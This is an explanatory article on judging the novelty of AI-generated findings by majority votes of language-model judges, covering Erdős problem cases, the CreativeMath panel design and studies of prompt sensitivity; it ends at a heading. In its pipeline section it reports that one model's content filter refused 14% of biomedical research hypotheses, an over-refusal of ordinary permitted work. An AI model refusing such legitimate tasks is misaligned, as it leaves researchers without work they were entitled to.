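# Judging the Novelty of AI-Generated Findings by a Majority Vote of Language Models

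## What does it mean to call an AI-generated finding novel?

AI systems now produce the kinds of findings that researchers publish, such as hypotheses, research ideas, proofs and patterns in data. Anyone who wants to build on such a finding needs to know whether it is right and whether someone else found it first. A finding is novel if it does not already appear, in substance, in a stated body of earlier work. Checking this takes a lot of reading, so developers often show the finding to several language models, ask each one to answer "novel" or "not novel", and accept the majority answer.

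A model in this role is an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) prompted to evaluate a text instead of producing one. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of such judges on programming tasks, writes the judging step as J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q), where p is the task, r is the response under evaluation, q is the instruction to act as a judge, ⊕ joins the pieces into one prompt, and J is the verdict. The contents of the prompt and what the model retains from its training limit the quality of the verdict.

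When a language model grades a maths test, its prompt can include a reference answer to rate the response against, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls reference-guided scoring. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) has its judges score a single student's solution this way, using a rubric and a reference answer. Novelty questions have no such answer key. A key would have to list everything already known, in every wording and notation, and there would be little need for a judge if that list existed.

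### New to whom?

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, separates two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, however many others had it before. It is historically creative if, "so far as we know", nobody else has had it. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but it was still imaginative of the girl to think of it. Boden (2009) applies the distinction to software in *Computer Models of Creativity*, where programs that rediscover centuries-old scientific generalisations count as creative only in the psychological sense.

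Even novelty in the psychological sense is hard to establish for a language model. We can ask the girl whether she has read the play, but a model has trained on a large share of the world's text, and an outsider usually cannot tell which parts it retained. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. In December 2025 the team set Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, to work on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which an online database still listed as open. For three of them, Aletheia produced a correct solution that human checkers later found in the literature. The team read the agent's reasoning logs and saw no sign of copying, but they could not rule out that the model had absorbed the solutions in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

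A judge can test a finding's novelty only relative to a comparison set, the earlier work against which somebody checks the finding. This sense of novelty falls between "new to the system" and "new to all recorded work." The set may be a handful of abstracts in the prompt, the results of a literature search, or whatever the model remembers. What the set includes can change the verdict. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes a system that checks theorems for novelty, and rejects the rule that a theorem is new if Mathlib, the main library of computer-checked mathematics, lacks it. Mathlib omits many trivial statements, as well as most published mathematics, which nobody has yet translated into its formal language. Porto's system also discards later papers, because only earlier work can show that a theorem isn't new, and excludes the paper under examination, which would otherwise count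 as earlier work.

The phrase "in substance" also leaves room for interpretation. Porto's system has an LLM judge label each earlier theorem as equivalent to the new one, a generalisation of it, a specialisation of it, or different. If the earlier theorem is more general, the new one follows from it, though perhaps nobody ever wrote it down, and whether that makes it old depends on the definition of novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) treats novelty as a matter of degree. On its five-point scale, 1 means that every aspect exists in prior work and 5 means a highly innovative idea that prior work does not contain. The middle score covers new combinations of known approaches, known approaches in new contexts, and incremental updates. A yes-or-no verdict requires a cutoff on this scale, and two judges who agree about the literature can still disagree about where to put it.

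### Correct, surprising, obvious, important

Novelty is easy to confuse with value, surprise, non-obviousness and importance. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad et al., 2025) distinguishes it from value, which covers whether an idea is correct, plausible, feasible or useful. A false proof, for example, can be entirely novel. Surprise depends on what the observer expected. Boden says an idea may surprise because it was improbable, because it fits a familiar style in a way nobody had noticed, or because it had seemed impossible. Non-obviousness depends on what a competent person could have worked out from existing knowledge. Patent law requires it separately from novelty, and Boden mentions a chip designed by an AI program that won a patent under the rule that an invention must not be "obvious to a person skilled in the art". Importance is a judgment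 about consequences, and people often revise it decades later.

Two of the Erdős problems show that novelty is separate from both correctness and significance. For problem 397, Aletheia found a correct and simple counterexample. After a different pair of AI systems found the same one, the problem turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result was therefore not novel, even though it was correct and the database had listed the problem as open. Aletheia's solution to problem 652 was the first, as far as Feng and colleagues could tell, but it was an immediate reduction to published results. The team counted five seemingly novel solutions in all and judged that none was enough for a research paper on its own; some were at the level of graduate exercises.

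The wording of a judge's instructions can blur these distinctions. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, a controlled study of LLM novelty judges, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked the judges whether an idea was novel enough for a leading AI conference and told them to give no credit for trivial innovation. A straightforward combination of known methods fails that test even if nobody has tried it before. On Schopf and Färber's scale, the same idea could earn the middle score, "somewhat novel". Both standards are reasonable, but the first also requires non-obviousness, and probably some importance, so votes cast under one standard don't settle whether an idea meets the other.

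### One earlier paper is enough

A finding is novel relative to a comparison set if no item in the set contains it in substance. A single counterexample therefore disproves novelty for that set and for every larger set that includes it. A finding that is novel relative to one set is also novel relative to any part of that set, but it may not be novel relative to a larger one. The largest set is all recorded work, which no practical search can fully cover because it includes unindexed theses, forgotten journals and remarks in papers about other subjects.

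Erdős problem 728 is a well-documented case. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a computer-checked proof. A forum participant with a strong record of finding old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved searched for one here and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that no earlier solution had turned up but that one might exist, "as it is impossible to disprove the possibility". Within days, the mathematician Carl Pomerance replied that a similar result should follow from modifying an argument in his own earlier paper. That does not make the proof old, but it shows how close a finding can be to existing work even when no earlier solution is known.

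*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a proof accepted by a proof assistant may still not be historically novel, because the assistant only checks the proof against the formal statement. The same survey tallied a community register of AI work on the Erdős problems, with data up to 30 June 2026. By the lower of its two counts, nobody had identified comparable literature for 57 of the results with little human involvement, and for another 24 somebody identified it only afterwards. So precedents have since been found for about three in ten of the results that had no known precedent at the start. More searching may turn up precedents for others.

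Feng and colleagues saw the same drift in their own project, where their count of novel autonomous solutions fell from nine to five as they searched further and consulted outside experts. The four that dropped out were false positives, findings that a human or machine judge has wrongly called novel. The team describes even its published classification as initial and "at best, an upper bound on novelty", and expects further investigation by the public to revise it. Problem 1089, one of the three rediscoveries, shows how hard an earlier solution can be to find. A 1981 paper answers it in an offhand remark, seemingly without realising that this resolved an Erdős problem, so a search for the problem by name would probably have missed it.

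Even the database's label "open" is this kind of judgment, since it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that 685 of the database's 1,105 problems were open at the end of October 2025, and that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the database had not marked as solved.

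A verdict of "novel" means that the judge found no match in its comparison set. The verdict can be wrong because the set omits the earlier work, or because the judge fails to recognise that work under a different notation or name. "Not novel" can also be wrong, since models sometimes mistake a resemblance for a match, but if the judge names the earlier paper, a sceptic can settle the matter by reading it. A "not novel" verdict without a source is almost as hard to check as a "novel" verdict, because neither identifies a paper to read.

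### The vocabulary of LLM judging

Developers ask a model to judge novelty in two main formats. In pointwise judging, the model sees one finding and gives a verdict or a score for it alone, as in a vote on "novel" or "not novel". In pairwise judging, it sees two findings and picks the more novel one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the pairwise format, for general use, as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns one of the two. When applied to novelty, this function returns a winner even if both ideas are decades old, so pairwise judging can rank the output of two AI systems but cannot show that either has produced anything new.

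Many prompts include instructions to write out reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before giving a verdict. In a novelty judgment, the model typically names the finding's main contribution, recalls or reads related work, and assesses whether the overlap is substantial.

A panel consists of several LLM judges, normally different models, whose separate verdicts somebody combines. The rule of combination is the voting threshold. With n judges, let vᵢ equal 1 if judge i answers "novel" and 0 if it answers "not novel". The panel's verdict is "novel" when

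v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≥ k,

where k is the threshold. For three judges, k = 2 is a majority and k = 3 is unanimity. Raising k can only turn "novel" verdicts into "not novel" ones, so a stricter panel lets through fewer false positives and throws out more findings that really are new.

Asking one model several times is different from asking several models, although the votes are counted the same way. Sternlicht and colleagues take the majority of three calls to the same model for each pointwise verdict. In their pairwise tests they make six calls, three for each order of presentation, because judges tend to favour an idea for its position in the prompt. Repeated calls reduce the effect of randomness in one model's answers, but they don't add a model with different knowledge of the literature, which is much of the reason for mixing models.

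### Why developers ask models at all

Experts could judge novelty instead, but there are too few of them. Aletheia's built-in verifier filtered its answers to the 700 problems, leaving 212 that were potentially correct. Non-specialist mathematicians cut these to 27 candidates before the specialists began. Feng and colleagues report that the hardest step for the experts was finding out whether a solution already existed, harder than checking that it was correct.

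The volume of AI-generated findings has grown since. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, drawn from about 4,000 attempted problems. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that about half of them were unverified at release. Porto cites an earlier program, LeanConjecturer, that generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 seed files. The computer science professor who checked labels for Sternlicht and colleagues needed roughly five hours for 30 pairs of ideas, or ten minutes a pair. At that rate, checking 12,289 items would take about 2,000 hours, a full working year. Conjectures are not research ideas, and some would take seconds to dismiss, but the scale of the task explains the appeal of a judge that is immediate and cheap.

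Some developers report the verdicts as a measure of how inventive a system is, while others build the judge into the system to filter and refine candidate ideas before any person sees them. When the judge filters ideas, a reader may still recognise an old idea that it passes as novel, but a new idea that it rejects may never reach anyone who could object.

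## How does a panel of models reach a verdict?

The procedure is much the same whether the finding is a proof or a hypothesis about a disease. Somebody first has to isolate the claim. Language models tend to add background and motivation to a hypothesis, often with a sentence or two about how original it is, but the judges need only the part that earlier work could contain. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) describes a system that reads AI papers and proposes hypotheses, each with a prediction, an expected result and a way to test it. A claim in that form is specific enough for a judge to say whether an earlier paper made it.

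The judges also need earlier work to compare the claim with. ShadowMiner uses an embedding search, which represents each text as a list of numbers and picks the papers whose numbers are closest to those of the hypothesis. If the earlier work is short, as with solutions to a school maths problem, the developer can paste it into the prompt. If the developer supplies nothing, each judge relies on whatever it retained from training, which differs from model to model and which nobody can inspect.

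The next step is to set criteria for novelty, because judges given only the word "novel" would each pick their own cutoff. Each judge then receives the same prompt in a separate call, so it cannot see the others' answers and its mistakes cannot influence their votes. A judge may write out its reasoning, and it ends with a verdict in a fixed form, such as YES or NO, that a program can count.

The threshold is simple to apply if every judge returns one of two answers. ShadowMiner allows three (exists, new or unclear), so three judges could give three different answers, and the developer needs a rule for that case. Judges can also fail to answer. *HypoKG* (Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar, 2026), a test of biomedical hypotheses, dropped Claude Sonnet as a judge because its content filter refused 14% of the hypotheses in an initial evaluation. If a three-judge panel loses a vote this way, the remaining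 two judges can tie.

The last step is to record how each model voted, because a majority rule labels a finding "novel" whether the vote is 3–0 or 2–1. Anyone can then recount the votes under a stricter threshold, or without a model they have reason to distrust.

### The CreativeMath benchmark

CreativeMath is an early, well-documented example of such a panel. It tests whether a model can solve a competition problem in a way that differs from the solutions in its prompt. In *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, Ye, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 6,469 problems with 14,223 solutions from Art of Problem Solving, a website where competitors post solutions to past contests. The problems came from eight competitions, ranging from a middle-school contest to the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experiment used 50 randomly chosen problems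 from each competition, for a total of 400 problems with 605 known solutions.

In each trial, a model receives a problem and some of its known solutions and has to produce a different one. The prompt lists the known solutions in the order people posted them. A problem with three known solutions yields three trials, which supply the first solution, the first two, and all three. The 400 problems yield 605 trials, which the paper calls samples, and ten models attempted all of them.

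The judges were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three first had to vote YES on whether a new solution was correct. The panel then compared it with the supplied solutions, and two of the three votes were enough to call it novel. If the solution was judged novel, the panel compared it with known solutions that the generating model had not seen. It labeled the solution "novel-known" if it matched any of these and "novel-unknown" if it matched none.

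Ye and colleagues required unanimity on correctness so that only "fully reliable solutions" would go forward. They required only a majority on novelty because they regard it as subjective and wanted to balance different perspectives "without being overly restrictive". This reasoning is sensible up to a point. If one of three judges calls a proof wrong, that judge may well have found an error, whereas a lone "not novel" vote may only mean that the judge has a different standard for novelty.

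To fix that line, the team agreed on five criteria in consultation with several mathematicians. Two solutions count as different if:

- their methods are fundamentally different, such as algebra and geometry;
- their intermediate steps vary significantly;
- they rest on different assumptions;
- one generalises to a broader class of problems and the other does not;
- one is much simpler or more complex than the other.

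These criteria are all reasons to answer "novel". The prompt gives no reasons to answer "not novel" and doesn't specify how many criteria a solution has to meet. The last criterion is easy to meet, since a needlessly roundabout version of a known solution would satisfy it. The generating model also receives these judging criteria before it starts.

Models asked for something new often add a few sentences on why their answer is new. Ye and colleagues removed these sentences by hand before the judging so that a model couldn't gain votes by arguing well for an ordinary solution.

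An invented example shows how the stages fit together. Suppose the problem is to add up the odd numbers from 1 to 99, and the website has three solutions. The first uses the formula for an arithmetic series. The second pairs the smallest number with the largest (1 with 99, then 3 with 97, and so on), which gives 25 pairs that each sum to 100. The third builds a square of dots, adding each odd number as an L-shaped layer around the previous square. The model is given only the first solution and answers that every odd number is a difference of consecutive squares (1 = 1² − 0², 3 = 2² − 1², 5 = 3² − 2²), so everything in the sum cancels except 50² = 2,500.

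| Question to the panel | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini | Votes needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | YES | YES | YES | 3 | correct |
| Does it differ from the supplied solution? | YES | NO | YES | 2 | novel |
| Does it differ from the two held-back solutions? | NO | NO | YES | 2 | novel-known |

In the last row, two judges vote NO because an L-shaped layer of dots is a difference of consecutive squares, so the model has rewritten the drawing in algebra. The third votes YES because one side is a picture and the other is a formula. The written criteria support both readings.

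### One real problem and two flawed solutions

The appendix of an earlier version of the paper, Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024), contains the prompts and a real case. The task in that case is to find the largest power of 2 that divides 13⁴ − 11⁴, given five options. The answer is 32 (option C), because 13⁴ − 11⁴ = 13,920 = 32 × 435, and 435 is odd.

The model Yi-1.5-34B factored the expression, concluded several times that the largest power was 16, and then answered 32. All three judges rejected this solution.

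Gemini 1.5 Pro's solution uses the fact that if 13⁴ and 11⁴ leave the same remainder when divided by some number, that number divides their difference. It establishes that 8 and 16 divide the difference, although it gives the remainder of 13 divided by 8 as 1 instead of 5. For 32, it gives the remainder of 11² = 121 as 5 instead of 25, which leads to the false conclusion that 32 does not divide the difference. It then states that the largest power of 2 is 32 because the difference is divisible by 16 but not by 32. All three judges, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, passed the solution as correct and then voted it novel. Ye and colleagues also describe it as correct.

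Under the correctness prompt, the models had to judge only whether the new solution "leads to the same result as the reference solutions". Both solutions end on 32, so both should get a YES if the prompt is taken literally and a NO if the reasoning has to be sound. The panel was unanimous on each solution but applied a different standard to each. A single printed case gives no error rate, but it shows that an invalid argument can pass a unanimous vote and be counted as a novel solution.

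The prompts called for only a YES or NO, but Claude's printed answer on novelty goes through the five criteria. It votes YES on the grounds that using remainders is a fundamentally different approach from factoring and that the intermediate steps differ. This comparison of methods is fair, since none of the four known solutions in the prompt uses remainders. Claude's answer does not mention the false arithmetic, which the novelty prompt did not cover.

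### What the figures support

Gemini 1.5 Pro came first among the ten generating models. The panel judged 69.92% of its solutions correct and 66.94% both correct and novel, so nearly all of its correct solutions counted as novel. That share varied across the ten models.

| Generating model | Correct | Correct and novel | Novel share of correct | Link to the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.92% | 66.94% | 95.75% | is one of the judges |
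| Llama 3 70B | 58.84% | 48.76% | 82.87% | none |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.84% | 44.63% | 74.59% | same company as Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 63.47% | 30.91% | 48.70% | none |
| GPT-4o | 60.83% | 30.08% | 49.46% | same company as GPT-4 |

The winner, Gemini, was also a voter, and language models may favour their own writing. The voting rules limit the effect of any such bias. Gemini could not pass a solution on its own at any stage, and its vote on novelty was decisive only where GPT-4 and Claude disagreed. GPT-4o did worse than Llama, although the panel included the closely related GPT-4 and no model closely related to Llama. Ye and colleagues do not publish how the votes split, so it is impossible to tell how many of Gemini's novel solutions depended on its own vote.

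Averaged over the ten models, about 95% of the solutions judged novel matched no known human solution, which Ye and colleagues take as evidence of originality "surpassing human ingenuity". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most trials had no held-back solutions to match. The last trial for each problem gives the model being tested every solution on file, so in 400 of the 605 trials there was nothing left for the final comparison. Any solution already judged novel in those trials automatically became "novel-unknown". For 246 of the 400 problems, the website had supplied only one solution.

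The published percentages for Gemini 1.5 Pro allow a rough correction. They correspond to 405 novel solutions, about 272 of which came from trials where no human solutions were held back. The other 133 could be compared with human solutions that Gemini had not seen, and nine of them matched one. That is about 7%, rather than the 2% implied by the headline ratio. Most of the 133 still passed, but the criteria make passing easy.

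Even a real comparison covers only solutions posted on one website, Art of Problem Solving. Ye and colleagues argue that the site comes close to a complete set of workable human solutions because so many competitors contribute to it. But the 400 problems in the experiment had an average of 1.5 solutions each, compared with 2.2 in the full collection, perhaps partly because the team only used problems whose solutions all fitted into a short prompt. The comparison left out textbooks, official solutions and classroom notes, and people who solve a problem in an ordinary way have little reason to post their solution. "Novel-unknown" therefore means that at least two of the three models found no match among one or two posted solutions.

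In the paper's trials with one supplied solution, the share of correct answers fell from 72% on the easiest contest to about 35% on the olympiads, while the novel share of those correct answers rose from 55% to as much as 83%. Ye and colleagues take this to suggest that harder problems push models towards creativity, but the rise may also reflect the type of problem. Olympiad problems mostly ask for proofs, and two long proofs of the same statement will almost always differ in their intermediate steps, which is enough to meet a criterion for novelty. The correctness check is also weakest on these problems, because every attempted proof ends with the same result.

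In 17 trials, eight of the models all produced solutions that the panel judged novel, and the team used the novelty prompt to compare these solutions with one another. The most similar pairs of models matched in only 47% of the trials, and the least similar pair in 6%. The solutions may really be varied, or the prompt may make it easy for solutions to count as different.

### A later version of the same test

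Ye and colleagues report no human check of the judges' verdicts. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a broader test of model creativity, reuses the task and adds a human check. Three annotators from computer science rated the novelty of 48 solutions. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The panel passed a statistical test of whether it could replace one of the annotators, with some allowance for error. But the annotators and models applied slightly different definitions of novelty, because only the annotators were given a sixth rule, which was to mark solutions to very simple problems as not novel.

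The new version still decides novelty by a majority vote of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Claude alone now judges correctness, which previously required a unanimous vote. The team made this change after checking 50 examples by hand and finding Claude the most reliable of the three. Its verdicts agreed with human checkers on 91% of 78 solutions. The team also removed 27 proof problems to make the judging more reliable. DeepSeek-R1, which was not a judge, came first with 80.31% correct and novel. Each of the three judges still voted on its own work.

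*CreativityPrism*'s biggest change is to drop the comparison with held-back solutions. The paper argues that a model cannot deliberately avoid solutions it has never seen, so whether it matches one is partly luck. That is a fair objection for measuring how inventive a model is when it has examples to depart from. It doesn't matter for judging whether a finding is new, because a match makes the finding old however the match came about.

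The paper's own example of a novel solution shows the effect of using only some of the known solutions as references. The problem is again 13⁴ − 11⁴, and the two references both use factoring. GPT-4.1 expanded both powers with the binomial theorem, subtracted 14,641 from 28,561 to get 13,920, and halved the result until it became odd. The fourth solution in CreativeMath's file computes the same two powers, suggesting Pascal's triangle (a table of the coefficients in the binomial theorem) for the expansion, subtracts to get 13,920, and tests which of the options divides it. The two solutions are close to the same in substance, so although GPT-4.1's answer looks new next to two references, its novelty would be hard to defend next to all four.

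### Repeated calls and outside judges

Some developers call one model several times instead of polling several models, as Sternlicht and colleagues did with their majority of three calls. Li, Torres-Garcia and colleagues (2025) combined both approaches in *FrontierScience Bench*. They took 88 AI papers, removed the description of the methods and asked models to predict it. Several judges, excluding the model that made the prediction, then scored it from 1 to 10 for closeness to the original, with a rubric and written reasoning. Each judge scored it five times, a majority vote settled that judge's score, and the final score was the average across judges.

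The benchmark measures nearly the opposite of novelty, since a good method that the original researchers had not thought of would score badly. Its panel design would carry over to novelty judgments, but little evidence supports it. Li and colleagues compared the panel with one human on ten predictions. The scores they list differ by 0.625 points on average, although they report 0.725 in the text. They also describe a panel of five models but name only four, and acknowledge that many evaluations used three.

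Excluding the generating model creates a problem when ranking several models, because each is then judged by a different panel. In CreativeMath, excluding Gemini 1.5 Pro from judging its own solutions would have left two judges. Both would have had to call a solution novel for it to win a majority, while solutions from rival models needed only two votes out of three. A substitute judge would bring the panel back to three, but it might be stricter or more lenient than the model it replaced.

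Okonkwo and colleagues partly solve this by having one judge score the hypotheses from every generating model. Their six models wrote 13,200 biomedical hypotheses. GPT-4o scored all of them except its own, which Qwen3-235B scored. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had generated none, scored all of them as a second judge. Its scores make it possible to check whether GPT-4o's hypotheses did better or worse because they had a different first judge. Gemini is not fully independent of the generators, though, since one of them, MedGemma, also comes from Google. The judges rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including "non-trivial novelty", and their total scores correlated at 0.776, where 1 is perfect. To turn these scores into a panel verdict, someone would still have to choose the novelty score at which a hypothesis counts as new.

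A developer who only wants to filter one system's output can avoid the ranking problem by choosing all the judges from other model families. The same panel then evaluates every finding, and none of the judges wrote any of them.

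## How do the instructions and written reasoning change a judge's verdict?

The members of a panel normally receive the same prompt. In October 2026, Sternlicht and colleagues tested how much its wording matters. They set up six judge models in a standard way, changed one design choice at a time, and recorded which verdicts changed and which were right.

To check the judges' verdicts, the researchers took ideas of known novelty from ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with a rating in the top tenth of its research area. A paper counted as less novel if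 most of its reviewers disputed its originality, none affirmed it, and the conference rejected it with a rating in the bottom tenth. There were 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The judges saw only the abstracts, without the experimental results.

These papers, which form the human-only set, come from opposite ends of the ratings, so a competent judge should tell them apart easily. The human-versus-generated set keeps the 154 novel papers and replaces the others with 154 ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model received only the name of a research area and a request for a novel idea, and it had one attempt and no access to the literature.

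No reviewer rated the generated ideas. The team assumes they are all less novel than papers whose originality reviewers unanimously praised. To check this, the team's computer science professor compared 30 pairs of ideas without knowing which idea in each pair came from a model. Opus 4.6, the strongest judge, had failed to pick the human idea in 25 of them. The professor picked it in all 30 and found none of the generated ideas novel. This supports the assumption for the pairs where it was most doubtful, but it is one expert's opinion, and the professor may have recognised machine-written abstracts by their style. The team also warns that the assumption is less safe for stronger generators.

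The study's main finding does not depend on it. If a judge gives different verdicts on the same pair under two prompts, at most one of them can be right. Suppose the verdicts differ on a share d of the pairs, and the two prompts have error rates e₁ and e₂. Then

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d,

whichever ideas are really more novel.

### A sentence about reviewers

The largest effect came from two short prompts for pairwise judging. In the "reviewer prompt", the judge reads that reviewers for a top AI conference found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and must pick the one they found novel. The "bare prompt" leaves out the conference reviewers, and the judge must pick the novel idea. The prompts are otherwise the same. They cast the model as a specialist reviewer of AI research, don't define novelty, and allow only the number of the chosen idea as an answer. The study's reference prompt is much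 longer and includes a definition of novelty, warnings against trivial novelty, and a request for written reasoning.

The table shows how often each judge picked the human idea in the 154 human-versus-generated pairs. A tie counts as a failure.

| Judge | Reference prompt | Reviewer prompt | Bare prompt | Reviewer minus bare (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 60% | 36% | 24 |
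| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 92% | 58% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86% | 100% | 73% | 27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 63% | 79% | 56% | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 82% | 76% | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 94% | 41% | 53 |

Without the sentence about reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 points, and 55.8% of its verdicts changed. By the inequality above, its error rates with and without the sentence add up to at least 55.8%. GPT-5.4 is therefore wrong on at least 27.9% of the pairs under at least one of the two prompts, however unreliable the labels are.

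Under the bare prompt, GPT-5.4 had fairly stable preferences, but they had little to do with the labels. Each verdict combines six calls. Random guessing would split them three against three on about 31% of the pairs, but GPT-5.4 tied on only about 10%.

Mentioning reviewers is not enough to produce the gain. When the judges read that reviewers found one idea *more* novel than the other, GPT-5.4 scored about 60%, and all six judges did worse than with the reference prompt. Perhaps the reference prompt's contrast between "novel" and "not novel" leads a judge to expect a wide gap and to look for the idea that would have impressed conference reviewers. The contrast is also false on this set, because no reviewer saw the generated ideas.

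Writing style does not explain the reviewer prompt's effect. Opus 4.6's perfect score could have meant that the judges were recognising real papers by their style, so Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. The reviewer prompt still helped every judge, and GPT-5.4's accuracy under the bare prompt fell further, to 22%. The judges may still have relied on how specific an idea was, since the rewritten plans preserve this and the professor had criticised some of the generated ideas as generic.

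On the human-only pairs, GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by about 7 points between the two prompts, while Opus 4.6's changed by 21. A developer who tested both judges on human papers would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the steadier one, even though its accuracy changed the most of the six judges on generated ideas.

The team also tested pairwise judging, a common way to compare two idea generators, without any labels. The judges compared ideas by Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas by Sonnet 4.5, and ideas by GPT-5.4 with ideas by GPT-5.1. Switching prompts changed between 13% and 56.5% of a judge's verdicts. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5's idea won 38% of its pairs under the reference prompt and 67% under the reviewer prompt, and a developer could report either figure in good faith. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) also reports instability and bias in LLM judges of creative writing and unconventional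 problem-solving.

### Criteria, effort and repeated calls

The reviewer prompt is no use to a panel that votes on one finding at a time, because it presupposes that exactly one of two ideas is novel. For these pointwise verdicts, Sternlicht and colleagues varied the longer reference prompt. It counts new concepts and methods as novel, along with non-trivial combinations of existing ones and extensions into unexplored problems. Three warnings follow:

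- a string of common methods is not novel unless the combination is highly unusual and creative;
- the judge must go by what the idea states and not by what it could become;
- a new algorithm is not automatically more novel than a new dataset or analysis.

The team scored the verdicts with macro-F1. For a given answer, such as "novel", F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the ideas that rightly received that answer, FP those that wrongly received it, and FN those that should have received it but did not. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for both answers, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows each judge's score on the human-versus-generated set and the change in points after each modification. Every change of more than four points is statistically significant, and most smaller ones are not.

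| Judge | Reference score | No warnings | No criteria at all | Low reasoning effort | Idea as a plan | One call instead of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1 | +12.7 | +8.9 | not available | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4 | −8.2 | +3.9 | +2.5 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 | +0.4 | +3.6 | −3.4 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | −5.7 | +0.9 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +2.0 |
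| GPT-5.2 | 64.5 | +6.3 | −4.9 | +3.2 | −6.3 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | +6.9 | −5.9 | +6.1 | −8.2 | +1.3 |

Removing the warnings helped three judges and hurt two, perhaps partly because some judges were stricter than others to begin with. Under the reference prompt, GPT-5.4's published scores correspond to 70 "novel" verdicts on the 154 human ideas and none on the generated ones, while Opus 4.6's correspond to 124 and 4. GPT-5.4 was therefore right about all the generated ideas but rejected more than half of the human ones, which reviewers had praised as original. Removing a warning against false novelty can only help a judge that strict, as long as it doesn't make the judge too lenient. This doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 got worse when the team also removed the definition of novelty.

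The same warnings affected pairwise judging more uniformly. Without them, all six judges were 5 to 13 points less accurate on the human-versus-generated pairs, counting a tie as half right, while accuracy on the human-only pairs changed little. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that generated ideas may more often be the kind of routine combination the warnings describe.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Reducing it from high to low never lowered a pointwise judge's score by more than 7 points on either set, and it improved GPT-5.4's score, although the team had expected novelty judgments to need a lot of reasoning. GPT-5.4 became more lenient at low effort, where its scores correspond to 88 human ideas and 3 generated ones judged novel. Opus 4.6 became stricter, with scores that correspond to 111 human ideas and 1 generated one. The cost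 of judging all 308 ideas with Opus 4.6 fell from $14.74 to $2.59.

Rewriting the ideas as plans lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and barely changed those of the other four judges. Supplying abstracts of related papers helped some judges but not others.

Taking the majority of three calls triples the cost and did little to improve pointwise verdicts. Four of the six judges scored slightly higher on this set with a single call. In pairwise judging, the majority reduced ties, from 33% of verdicts to 18% for Opus 4.5. It hardly reduced the effect of the prompt, because a bias that the prompt introduces is present in every call. GPT-5.4's accuracy under the reviewer and bare prompts differed by 59 points with one call per order of presentation and by 53 points with three.

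### When reasoning helps

These results seem to conflict with general research on LLM judges, probably because the tasks differ. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports that models that reason before they answer judge more accurately than models that don't, and that clever prompting of the non-reasoning models does not close the gap.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran the same small Qwen3 models as pairwise judges with reasoning mode on and off. On three general benchmarks, reasoning improved verdicts most in mathematics and coding, where a judge can check an answer step by step. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made verdicts worse. In the cases Zhang and colleagues examined, reasoning did harm when the judge widened the scope of the evaluation and brought in irrelevant considerations.

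The effect of written reasoning also depends on how hard the comparison is. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), when judges had to give a verdict without first writing an explanation, their verdicts generally became less reliable on clear-cut comparisons. On hard comparisons, the weaker models often got much worse, but a few of the strongest stayed about as reliable or improved slightly.

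Judging novelty requires both step-by-step checking and knowledge of the literature. Reasoning ought to help a judge check whether a proof uses the same argument as a known proof in the prompt. But it can't help the judge recall an earlier publication of the argument if the judge has never seen that paper. Reasoning also doesn't determine how different a proof must be to count as novel, and a longer argument gives the judge more differences to mention.

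### Good arguments and poor scores

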